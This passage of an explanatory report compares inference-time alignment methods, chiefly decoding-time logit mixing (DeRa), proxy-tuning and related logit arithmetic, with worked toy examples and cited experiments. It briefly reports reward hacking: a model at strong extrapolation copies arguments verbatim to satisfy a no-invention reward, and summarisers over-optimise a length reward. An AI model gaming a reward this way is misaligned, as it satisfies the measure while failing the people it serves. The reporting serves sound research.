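# Mixing model logits at decoding time compared with best-of-n sampling, reward-guided decoding and other inference-time alignment methods

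## What are inference-time alignment methods trying to achieve?

Inference-time alignment methods bring a language model's answers closer to human preferences by changing how the model generates text, without changing its parameters. Training-time alignment, the more common approach, adjusts the parameters until the model produces the preferred kind of answer. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) attributes the appeal of inference-time methods to their flexibility when the weights are frozen or inaccessible. These methods also make the strength of alignment easier to adjust. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that practitioners usually find the right strength by trial and error, training one model per setting, which is expensive when the models are large.

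Most of the methods compared here target, at least approximately, the same probability distribution over responses, even though their procedures look quite different. We can write that distribution down with a few lines of algebra.

### Tokens, preferences and rewards

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the network outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so a token v with logit h_v gets probability exp(h_v) / Σ_u exp(h_u). The system draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. The probability of a complete response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

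π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Liu and colleagues point out that this factorisation makes it easy to compute the log-probability of a response and to sample a new one. Neither is easy with the ideal distribution derived below, and this causes most of the difficulty in inference-time alignment.

Preference training starts from a reference model, π_ref, which developers have usually already fine-tuned on good example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reference model generates pairs of answers to the same prompt and human labellers pick the better answer in each pair. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number,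 r(x, y), for a complete response y to a prompt x.

The Bradley–Terry model links labellers' choices to numerical scores. If answers y₁ and y₂ have scores r₁ and r₂, it sets the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ at exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), which equals σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the training loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) from this model. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Both formulas depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the probability nor the loss.

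Reward scores are estimates from noisy data. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of only 68% and 72% in two early RLHF projects. Optimising too strongly for such scores leads to over-optimisation, in which the score rises while true quality falls.

### The objective and its exact solution

Korbak and colleagues show that maximizing average reward is not enough as a goal for alignment. If one response has the highest reward, the distribution π with the highest average reward produces only that response. This collapse would happen even with a perfect measure of human preference, because nothing in the goal favors keeping the original model's variety.

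RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = (average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. In the order used here, the average is over responses from π, so the penalty is large when the new distribution puts substantial probability on text that the reference model would rarely write. The regularisation strength β sets the size of the penalty per nat. Rafailov and colleagues also justify the penalty by noting that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on. Lambert reports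 in the September 2026 edition of his book that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty, although many developers of reasoning models have dropped it for long training runs whose rewards are harder to exploit.

The objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, both terms fit into one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ( r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

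J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

The denominator, π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), would itself be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. In general it sums to some other positive number, the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) produces a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

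Putting Z(x) π*(y|x) back in place of the denominator leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Lambert uses this derivation. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of J with respect to each π(y|x) to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the constraint that the probabilities sum to one.

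We call π* the tilted distribution because it is the reference distribution reweighted towards high reward. Notation varies between papers. For example, *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses exp(βr), so its β is the inverse of ours.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They find this reading most useful because it separates choosing a target distribution from producing samples from it. A system can therefore fail because the target misrepresents what people want, or because the procedure fails to sample accurately from a good target. Training and decoding are both part of producing the samples. Developers adjust the parameters of a preference-trained model, here the aligned model π_al, to bring it close to π*, but an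 exact match is not guaranteed.

### A four-response example

The whole comparison uses a toy case small enough to solve by hand. The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is exactly two tokens long, so the possible responses are AA, AB, BA and BB. The reference model gives A and B equal logits at both steps, so each token has probability 1/2 and each response has probability 1/4. The rewards are ln 4 for AA, 0 for AB, and ln 2 for both BA and BB. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller would prefer AA to AB with probability 4/5 and AA to BA with probability 2/3.

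With β = 1, each reference probability is multiplied by exp(r), and the products are then divided by their sum.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | exp(r) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | 4 | 1 | 4/9 |
| AB | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| BA | 1/4 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| BB | 1/4 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| Sum | 1 | | | Z = 9/4 | 1 |

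The KL divergence compares each tilted probability with 1/4. The ratios are 16/9 for AA, 4/9 for AB and 8/9 for each of the other two:

KL = (4/9) ln(16/9) + (1/9) ln(4/9) + (4/9) ln(8/9) = 0.2557 − 0.0901 − 0.0523 ≈ 0.113 nats

The mean reward is (4/9)(1.386) + (1/9)(0) + (4/9)(0.693) ≈ 0.924, against 0.693 for the reference model. The objective J is therefore 0.924 − 0.113 = 0.811, which equals log Z = ln(9/4), as expected from the derivation.

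A system that always returned AA would get a much higher reward, 1.386, but its KL divergence would be ln 4, also 1.386, so its J would be zero. The unmodified reference model has a higher J, because its reward is 0.693 and it has no KL penalty.

Changing β moves the target between these extremes. At β = 1/2, the factors 4, 1, 2 and 2 are squared, which raises the share of AA from 4/9 to 16/25. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the system that always answers AA, and for very large β it is almost identical to the reference model.

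### Win rate as a yardstick

Experiments often report the win rate, which is how often a judge, either a person or a strong language model, prefers one method's response to another's. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) formally defines it as the probability that a method's response has a higher true reward than a comparison model's response, with ties counting as half a win.

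In the example, suppose each response is compared with one from the reference model. AA beats three of the four equally likely responses and ties with itself, for a score of 7/8. AB scores 1/8, and BA and BB score 1/2 each. Weighting these scores by the tilted probabilities gives a win rate of 5/8, or 62.5%. The system that always answers AA reaches 87.5%. A method can therefore beat the tilted distribution on win rate while being far from it, so a win rate means little as a measure of closeness to the target unless the KL divergence is reported with it.

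Sriraman and Block prefer win rate to average reward for a more basic reason. Labellers only compare responses, and it is doubtful whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering those comparisons reveal. This objection also applies to the tilted distribution. Raising the reward of AA from ln 4 to 10 would not change the ordering of the four responses or each response's score against the reference model, but it would put almost all of the tilted distribution's probability on AA. The tilted distribution is therefore a meaningful target only if the spacing between rewards is meaningful, and that spacing depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

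### Why every method approximates

Z is easy to compute with four responses, but computing it exactly is infeasible for a real model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different responses of just 20 tokens, and an exact sum would require the reward model's score for each of them.

Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference model, as *Learning When to Think* writes it, so one can estimate it by sampling, but the estimate can be badly wrong because rare responses can dominate the average. Suppose one response in a million has r/β = 20 and all the others have a reward of zero. The rare response contributes about 485 to Z and everything else contributes about 1, yet a sample of a thousand responses would miss the rare one in 999 attempts out of 1,000 and give an estimate of exactly 1. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating Z, the partition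 function, takes a lot of computation for this kind of reason, and they designed their own training method so that it cancels out.

Knowing Z would not be enough to sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time. A decoder has to choose the first token before it has written the rest, and choosing it with exactly the right probability requires a similar sum over every possible continuation. Comparing the probabilities of two finished responses takes little computation, because Z cancels from their ratio. In the example, AA is four times as probable as AB under the tilted distribution, and this ratio can be computed without knowing that Z is 9/4.

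Each of the methods in this comparison finds its own substitute for the impossible sum:

- Logit mixing runs the reference model and an existing aligned model side by side and samples each token from a weighted sum of their logits, so that the aligned model stands in for the reward.
- Best-of-n draws n complete responses from the reference model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.
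- Reward-guided decoding adds a weighted score for the text so far to the log-probability of each candidate token; in the general form given in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the weight plays the part of 1/β, applied one token at a time.
- Weight averaging blends the parameters of the reference and aligned models into a single network and then samples from it as usual, which Liu and colleagues found cheaper than mixing logits but worse in performance.

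### Neighbouring techniques

Developers have other ways to change a model's behaviour at inference time. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they act before, during or after decoding. Prompting changes the input before decoding. The survey's best-known example is URIAL, which gives a model with no preference training a system prompt and three worked examples, and obtains results comparable to fine-tuning. Activation steering shifts the network's internal state during decoding. Rewriting corrects the finished answer afterwards.

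The survey includes logit mixing and reward guidance under the label "training-free". Neither method requires further training of the model that generates the text, but each relies on an aligned model or a reward model that has already been trained. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes them more exactly, as ways to reshape the token-level probabilities of a fixed model.

This report compares methods that reshape a model's output distribution or select among its outputs. Prompting, steering and rewriting can be used alongside any of these methods, but they generally have no reward r and strength β to define a tilted distribution, so there is no common target for measuring how close they come.

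## How does mixing logits work, and does it match a retrained model?

Liu and colleagues proposed decoding-time realignment (DeRa) to avoid training a separate model for every value of β. DeRa needs only the reference model and one aligned model, because a simple formula relates the tilted distributions for different values of β.

### Many strengths from one aligned model

Suppose developers have trained an aligned model at strength β, and that training went perfectly, so the model equals the tilted distribution π*_β. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution recovers the reward from the two models:

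r(x, y)/β = log( π*_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + log Z(x)

A different strength, β/λ, calls for multiplying each reference probability by exp(λr/β) instead of exp(r/β). Substituting the expression above gives

π*_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π*_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^λ = π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π*_β(y|x)^λ

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". Z(x)^λ is the same for every response, so that constant absorbs it. The result is a geometric mixture of the reference model and the aligned model. The reward model no longer appears because the ratio between the two models already contains all the required information about the reward.

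The four-response example confirms this. At β = 1, the ratios of tilted to reference probability are 16/9 for AA, 4/9 for AB, and 8/9 for BA and BB. Setting λ = 2 squares these ratios, and after normalisation AA has probability 16/25, which matches the earlier direct solution at β = 1/2. Setting λ = 0.5 takes their square roots, and normalising gives about 34% for AA, 17% for AB, and 24% each for BA and BB, which are the tilted probabilities for β = 2.

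For a real model, normalising the mixture would again require a sum over every possible response. DeRa therefore applies the same formula to each next token, where the sum covers only the vocabulary. Each next-token probability is exp(h) divided by a total, so raising the two models' probabilities to the powers 1−λ and λ and multiplying them gives exp(λh_al + (1−λ)h_ref), again up to a constant. The token rule is then

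next-token probabilities = softmax( λ h_al + (1−λ) h_ref )

The rule is exact for a single token but generally not for a whole response, a gap that the next section examines.

We can also write the mixed logits as h_ref + λ(h_al − h_ref), the reference logits plus λ times the change from alignment. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, and λ = 1 gives the aligned model. Values between 0 and 1 emulate stronger regularisation than the aligned model had in training, and values above 1 emulate weaker regularisation. For a model trained at β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 0.2 and λ = 2 to β = 0.05.

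### The algorithm, and one step by hand

DeRa generates a response as follows:

1. Give the prompt and the response so far to both models.
2. Multiply the aligned model's logits by λ and the reference model's by 1−λ, and add them.
3. Apply softmax to the sum and draw one token.
4. Append that token to the response and repeat until the draw is an end marker.

Both models continue the same text, so each must produce logits for a continuation it might not have generated itself. An operator can set a different λ for each user or prompt.

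One of the experiments described below involves rewriting a list of arguments as prose. This example uses a hypothetical step in that task, with a vocabulary of only three tokens: "and", a full stop, and a number that would make no sense at that point. The logits are invented.

| Next token | Reference logit | Aligned logit | Reference probability | Aligned probability | Mixed, λ = 0.5 | Mixed, λ = 2 |
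|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 2 | 1 | 62.2% | 26.5% | 43.7% | 4.9% |
| Full stop | 1.5 | 2 | 37.7% | 72.1% | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| Stray number | −6 | −2 | 0.02% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 35.9% |

At λ = 0.5 the mixed logits are 1.5, 1.75 and −4, and each probability falls between those of the two models. At λ = 2 the mixed logits are 0, 2.5 and 2. The probability of "and" drops to about 5%, as expected from a stronger push toward alignment, but the probability of the stray number rises to about 36%.

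This happens because extrapolation amplifies every difference between the two models, including accidental ones in tokens that neither model would normally produce. Alignment training left the stray number unlikely but multiplied its odds relative to the full stop by about 33. Setting λ = 2 multiplies those odds by 33 again, and at λ = 5 the stray number would have a probability above 99.99%.

### Comparisons with retrained models

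The direct test of DeRa is to train another model at strength β/λ and compare its responses with the mixture's. Liu and colleagues started with a toy task whose true reward they knew. They fine-tuned T5-small, a pretrained language model, on a summarisation dataset and aligned it at β = 0.1 with a reward of 0 for summaries between 40 and 50 units long and −1 for all others. As λ rose, the mixture and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths.

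Length is a poor measure of a summary's quality, since a model can earn the full reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right point. When a larger language model, Google's PaLM 2, compared the summaries, the win rates of both the mixtures and the retrained models fell as the length reward increased. The mixture therefore reproduced both the higher reward and the over-optimisation of a weakly regularised model.

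A more realistic experiment used Reddit posts and human preferences between summaries of them. The team trained one T5-Large model as the reward model and aligned another at β = 0.1. They then set λ to 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, equivalent to β values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained a separate model at each of those β values. They used PaLM 2 to compare summaries for 1,000 test prompts, randomly swapping the order of each pair to limit position bias.

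The mixtures and the retrained models had similar win rates, even when λ was above 1. Some mixtures with λ above 1 beat the original aligned model, which suggested that its regularisation (β = 0.1) was too strong, and retraining confirmed this. In a second version that used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for alignment, the DeRa results instead suggested that regularisation should be stronger.

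In the same study, Liu and colleagues report a less favourable result from pairs of summaries that people had ranked. They checked how often a model gave the preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. The mixture and the retrained models agreed closely at small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew. Liu and colleagues expected this because they regard the token rule as a poor approximation in the extrapolation range.

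These results are compatible, because models with similar win rates can have different distributions. There is good evidence that DeRa predicts which regularisation strength will score well, but weaker evidence that it samples from the same distribution as a model trained at that strength. The authors claim only the first, and they expected task performance to correlate, not to match perfectly. The retrained models are also an imperfect standard, because training only approximates the tilted distribution.

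A test on Zephyr-7b, an openly available chat model, shows how developers might use such predictions. Researchers varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and scored the responses on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The original model, at λ = 1, scored close to the best, and λ = 0.5 was nearly as good. The researchers guessed that a model trained at that lower strength would keep more of the reference model's mathematical ability, which alignment training tends to reduce. Retraining at β = 0.2 produced an MT-Bench score of 7.23, against 7.37 for the original, and a higher average on a separate leaderboard that includes school mathematics. Developers can thus use mixing to narrow the search for a training strength, then deploy a single retrained model instead of running two models for every token.

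Image generation provides further evidence on interpolation. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, drawing each step from a Gaussian distribution instead of choosing a token. When λ is between 0 and 1, a geometric mixture of two Gaussians is also Gaussian, so a formula gives the mixture exactly at each step. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) aligned the image model SDXL at six regularisation strengths, then used mixtures based on the model aligned at one strength to imitate the others.

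Over 15 such pairs with λ between 0 and 1, the average error in PickScore, an automatic measure of how well people would like an image, was 0.00036. The scores averaged 0.2305 with a standard deviation of 0.0014, so the average error was about a quarter of the standard deviation. The approximation is good enough to rank most strengths, though perhaps not two neighbouring ones.

### Raising λ above 1

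Extrapolation is meant to approximate a more strongly aligned model than any that has been trained, but it can fail, as the rewriting task shows. Liu and colleagues gave PaLM 2 a list of arguments for and against a proposal and asked for a natural paragraph that added nothing new. They trained a classifier to detect invented content and used it to provide the reward. They aligned the model at β = 0.1 and tried λ from 0.011 to 10.

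One list gave two arguments about bankruptcy relief for student debt. With λ = 0.011, the model added a claim about low-income borrowers that was not in the list. With λ = 2, it reported the two arguments accurately in ordinary prose. With λ = 5, it copied them word for word and put a stray number and a fragment of formatting between them. The copying is reward hacking, since it is a perfect way to avoid adding content, and the stray characters resemble the amplified accident in the three-token example. The reinforcement learning dataset had only 91 examples, and the reported evidence for this task is qualitative, with no comparison with retrained models.

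Manujith and colleagues found that image models also produce artefacts and worse aesthetics when λ is well above 1. They note that extrapolation can make the mixed distribution's variance invalid, but under their formula this can't happen when the two models have equal variances, as they do in the standard setting. The damage there probably has another cause, such as an exaggerated shift in the predicted image.

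Moderate extrapolation can still be useful. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, applied DeRa at λ = 2 to models they had aligned with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate rose from 26.2% to 36.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.5% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. Both models also improved on the study's two other chat benchmarks. Results for smaller models were less consistent. A 3B Llama model rose from 11.6% to 19.8% on Arena-Hard but did worse on MT-Bench, and a 1.5B Qwen model fell from 15.6% to 9.9% on Arena-Hard.

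Each comparison is with the aligned model at λ = 1, not with a model trained at β/2, so these figures show that λ = 2 can improve a model but not that it matches retraining. The results for the small models also need some caution, because the paper lists identical scores for two different models on another benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues also used the mixed distribution as a teacher, training a single model to imitate it. The reference was a 1.5B reasoning model, and the aligned model was a version of it that reinforcement learning had made more accurate and concise. A student trained with mild extrapolation (λ = 1.5) used 37% fewer tokens than the reference and solved 41% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with the reference's 30%. A student trained with much stronger extrapolation (λ = 10) used 51% fewer tokens but solved just under 30% of the problems.

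### Borrowing the shift from a smaller model

DeRa requires an aligned version of the model that generates the text. If developers have aligned only a smaller model, they can take the shift from that one instead:

π_mixed(y|x) ∝ π_large(y|x) · π_small,tuned(y|x) / π_small,ref(y|x)

Taking logarithms token by token turns this into another sum of logits, h_large + (h_small,tuned − h_small,ref). *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula from the KL-regularised objective and calls the method emulated fine-tuning. The logarithm of the ratio between the two small models is the log-ratio reward. If the small tuned model were the exact optimum for some reward r at strength β, the ratio would be exp(r/β) up to a constant. Multiplying π_large by this ratio would then give the exact tilted distribution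 for the large model.

At the level of whole responses, then, the formula requires the small pair to have captured the reward accurately, even if the large and small models behave differently. That is plausible for a preference such as "answer the question politely", but much less so for "get the calculation right", since a small model may be unable to distinguish correct calculations from incorrect ones.

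A different team from DeRa's, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), tested the same sum of logits in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and called it proxy-tuning. They took the difference between the logits of the 7B Llama 2 chat and base models and added it to the logits of the 70B base model. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better except for toxicity.

| Benchmark | 70B base | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
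|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, arithmetic word problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic continuations | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Averaged over these measures, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models at 70B and 91% at 13B. The results varied widely by task. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the proxy-tuned model beat the chat model, which the authors take as a hint that direct tuning damages some knowledge. On arithmetic, proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

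The base model is also an easy baseline to beat because it hardly follows instructions. Anyone using proxy-tuning already has the 7B chat model, and the method closed 31% of the arithmetic gap and 70% of the AlpacaFarm gap when measured from that model.

Adding a larger model did not always help. The team repeated the experiment with a 7B model further trained on code. On the CodexEval programming benchmark, the 7B model alone solved 68.9% of problems within ten attempts, compared with 65.7% for the proxy-tuned 13B model and 70.7% for the proxy-tuned 70B model. On a second programming benchmark, the 7B model alone beat both proxy-tuned models. The authors suggest that general pretraining at a larger scale contributes little once a model has specialised.

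In arithmetic solutions, proxy-tuning raised the probability of its chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of an equation, where the model sets up the reasoning, and 0.056 on the right-hand side, where only one answer is correct. Proxy-tuning mostly changed the approach and style of an answer, which fits the smaller gain in arithmetic accuracy. Multiplying the logit shift by a weight α adjusts its strength, much as λ does. On TruthfulQA, answers became steadily more truthful as α rose from 0.2 to 2, but they were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because the model declined more questions at stronger settings.

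Mitchell and colleagues used the formula to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Adding a small model's fine-tuning shift to a large base model mainly improved factual accuracy over the small tuned model, achieving nearly 70% of the large tuned model's gain. Adding a large model's shift to a small base model mainly improved helpfulness. They found this pattern in three model families, using 256 prompts from each of two datasets.

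GPT-4 graded the answers, but it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements by hand, they sided with GPT-4 in 77%. This suggests that GPT-4 was more reliable than the hurried annotators, but the factuality scores still contain considerable noise.

The same study identified a weakness related to the stray number above. When the small base model gives a token a tiny probability, dividing by that probability can greatly inflate the token's weight. Restricting the adjustment to tokens to which the small tuned model gave a high enough probability reduced factual errors slightly at the loosest setting, from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter settings increased them. The problem had little practical effect in these experiments, which did not extrapolate the shift beyond its natural size.

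Summing logits token by token requires the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes a version that combines predictions over bytes instead, so the models can have different vocabularies. Proxy-tuning a Llama 3.1 model this way gave better results than either the base model or the small tuned model alone.

### Transferring long reasoning

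More recently, researchers have tested whether a small model can transfer a reasoning habit as well as a conversational style. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps in which they check results and abandon failed approaches. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThinkLogit, which adds the logit difference between a 1.5B reasoning model and its base version to the logits of Qwen2.5-32B, a model that does not produce such chains on its own.

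ThinkLogit raised the average score over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming from 35.0% to 42.5%. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the large model scored 14.6%, the small one 16.2% and the mixture 22.5%. A 32B model trained directly on 800,000 reasoning examples scored 45.8% on the same competition. Overall, ThinkLogit closed 30% of the gap to that model and 45% of the gap to a weaker one trained on 1,000 examples.

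These fractions are well below the 88% that proxy-tuning achieved for instruction following. The models and baselines differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference is in the direction the derivation suggests. A small model can make a larger one check its work more often, but is less able to guide the checking. Words associated with backtracking and verification became much more common in the mixture's output. According to Zhang and colleagues, the mixture's failures included inventing contradictions and being unable to recover from wrong assumptions.

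Forcing the model to write longer answers by replacing the end marker with a word such as "Wait" did not produce the same benefit. The model often repeated the same conclusion, and accuracy did not improve.

A fixed shift can also be a poor fit for a particular large model, so the researchers trained the small model further on pairs of solutions in which one of the two models was right and the other wrong. This raised the average relative gain over the unmodified large model from 21.5% to 24.2%. The additional training used only mathematics problems, and programming scores fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. The original small model also improved three large models from other families after the researchers matched its vocabulary to theirs by similarity of spelling. The largest gain was 25.9 percentage points, on a standard mathematics test.

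*RAST* (2025) suggests why such a small model can help. It found that base models already predicted more than 95% of the tokens in solutions written by their counterparts trained with reinforcement learning. If training mainly changes a few decisive tokens, the small model needs to adjust the logits usefully only at those points. However, a wrong adjustment at one of them can redirect the whole solution.

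### Removing knowledge

The same subtraction can also suppress a model's knowledge. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) wanted to test a language model's financial forecasts on past data, which is misleading if the model has memorised what happened next. Training a large model only on older text would avoid this but is expensive. They instead fine-tuned one small model on the material to retain and another on the material to forget, then added α(h_retain − h_forget) to the large model's logits. This makes a token less likely when the "forget" model gives it much more probability than the "retain" model does, and barely changes the large model's probabilities where the two small models agree.

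On MUSE, a benchmark for removing knowledge that uses a model retrained from scratch as the ideal, the method matched or outperformed earlier techniques, even when the small models were trigram models, which predict a word from the two before it and take almost no compute to run. On Google's 27B Gemma 3 model, the method substantially reduced recall of company mergers with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. The large model's parameters do not change, so the knowledge is still there and would reappear in its outputs as soon as an operator switched off the adjustment.

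Merchant and Levy found that formatting differences between the models could disrupt the method. For example, if the large model is about to write a company's name after a list number but the small models would write a stock symbol, the difference between the small models' logits at that step may be mostly noise. To address this, they fine-tuned the small models on questions and answers generated by the large model.

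### Similar arithmetic with other aims

The effect of adding and subtracting models' logits depends on how those models differ, so a method that does this is not necessarily a form of alignment.

| Technique | Combined logits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeRa | h_ref + λ(h_al − h_ref) | Change the strength of alignment |
| Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning | h_large + α(h_small,tuned − h_small,ref) | Apply a small model's tuning to a large model |
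| Contrastive decoding | h_large − α h_small | Produce more coherent and varied text |
| Classifier-free guidance | h_without prompt + γ(h_with prompt − h_without prompt) | Follow the prompt more closely |

Contrastive decoding subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's to try to isolate what the larger model does better. Neither model needs preference training, so the difference does not represent a reward, and the result does not approximate a tilted distribution for any β. Proxy-tuning contains the same kind of contrast if we group its terms as h_small,tuned + (h_large − h_small,ref). Liu, Han and colleagues point out that the small tuned model is then the starting point, and the contrast between the two untuned models supplies the benefit of scale. That contrast added little in the programming results where the small specialist did as well alone, which was often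 the case.

Classifier-free guidance compares a single model's predictions with and without the prompt. A larger γ strengthens the prompt's influence, whether or not people would like the result. In their diffusion experiments, Manujith and colleagues apply this guidance separately to the reference model and the aligned model at every step, then mix the two guided predictions with λ. An operator can therefore set adherence to the prompt and strength of alignment independently.

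## Why is mixing token by token different from mixing whole responses?

The mixture formula is exact for complete responses, but a decoder normalises it at every token, which generally produces a different distribution. The four-response example is small enough to compute both distributions.

At β = 1, the aligned model gives A a probability of 5/9 as the first token and 4/5 after an initial A. After an initial B, it gives each token probability 1/2. The reference model gives every token probability 1/2, so token-level mixing at λ = 2 squares the aligned model's probabilities and normalises them. The odds of A as the first token change from 5 to 4 to 25 to 16, which gives A a probability of 25/41. After an initial A, the odds of a second A change from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1.

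| | Exact, λ = 2 | Token by token, λ = 2 | Exact, λ = 0.5 | Token by token, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.640 | 0.574 | 0.343 | 0.352 |
| AB | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
| BA | 0.160 | 0.195 | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| BB | 0.160 | 0.195 | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| First token is A | 0.680 | 0.610 | 0.515 | 0.528 |

Both procedures make AA 16 times as likely as AB at λ = 2, so the error comes entirely from the choice of first token. Token-level mixing starts with A too rarely at λ = 2 and slightly too often at λ = 0.5. The KL divergence of the exact mixture from the token-level one is 0.011 nats at λ = 2 and about a thirtieth of that at λ = 0.5.

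### The missing look-ahead

The right probability for a token depends on what can follow it. Let E_β(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish an unfinished response s. Summing the tilted distribution over every continuation gives the exact rule for the next token v:

π*_β(v|s) ∝ π_ref(v|s) · E_β(s, v)

The logarithm of E_β is the prefix value, measured in units of β. A perfectly aligned model already contains the correct prefix values for the strength at which it was trained. Token-level mixing raises the ratio of the two models to the power λ, so it uses E_β(s, v)^λ, the λ-th power of the average of exp(r/β). The exact mixture needs E_{β/λ}(s, v), the average of exp(λr/β).

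By Jensen's inequality, the average of the λ-th powers is at least as large as the λ-th power of the average when λ is above 1, and at most as large when λ is between 0 and 1. The two are equal only if every continuation earns the same reward, so the prefix value at β/λ is generally not λ times the prefix value at β.

In the example, exp(r) is 4 or 1 after A, with an average of 2.5. Token-level mixing squares this average to get 6.25, while mixing whole responses averages the squares, 16 and 1, to get 8.5. After B, exp(r) is always 2, so both methods get 4. Token-level mixing therefore gives A a probability of 6.25/(6.25 + 4) = 0.610, while the correct probability is 8.5/(8.5 + 4) = 0.680.

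The aligned model's preference for A allows for the risk that it will continue with B, which it does one time in five. At λ = 2, B follows A only one time in 17, so A is a safer opening than the aligned model's probabilities imply. Token-level mixing makes B less likely at the second token but does not account for this when choosing the first, which is why its results differ from those of mixing whole responses.

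We can also express this difference through normalising constants, which makes it easier to correct. Liu and colleagues write the exact mixture with one constant for all responses and the token rule with a separate constant for every prefix. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, for the related case of temperature sampling, that the token-level probability of a response is its unnormalised exact weight divided by the product of the constants for its prefixes. The token-level and exact distributions agree only if that product is the same for every response.

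At λ = 2, the constant for the second token is 1.36 after A and 1 after B, so token-level mixing divides AA and AB by an extra 1.36. The constant is always 1 at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where the rule reproduces one of the models, so interpolation lies between two settings with no error. For λ above 1, the constant exceeds 1 wherever the models disagree and keeps growing with λ, so extrapolation has no error-free setting at its upper end.

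### A test with two prompts

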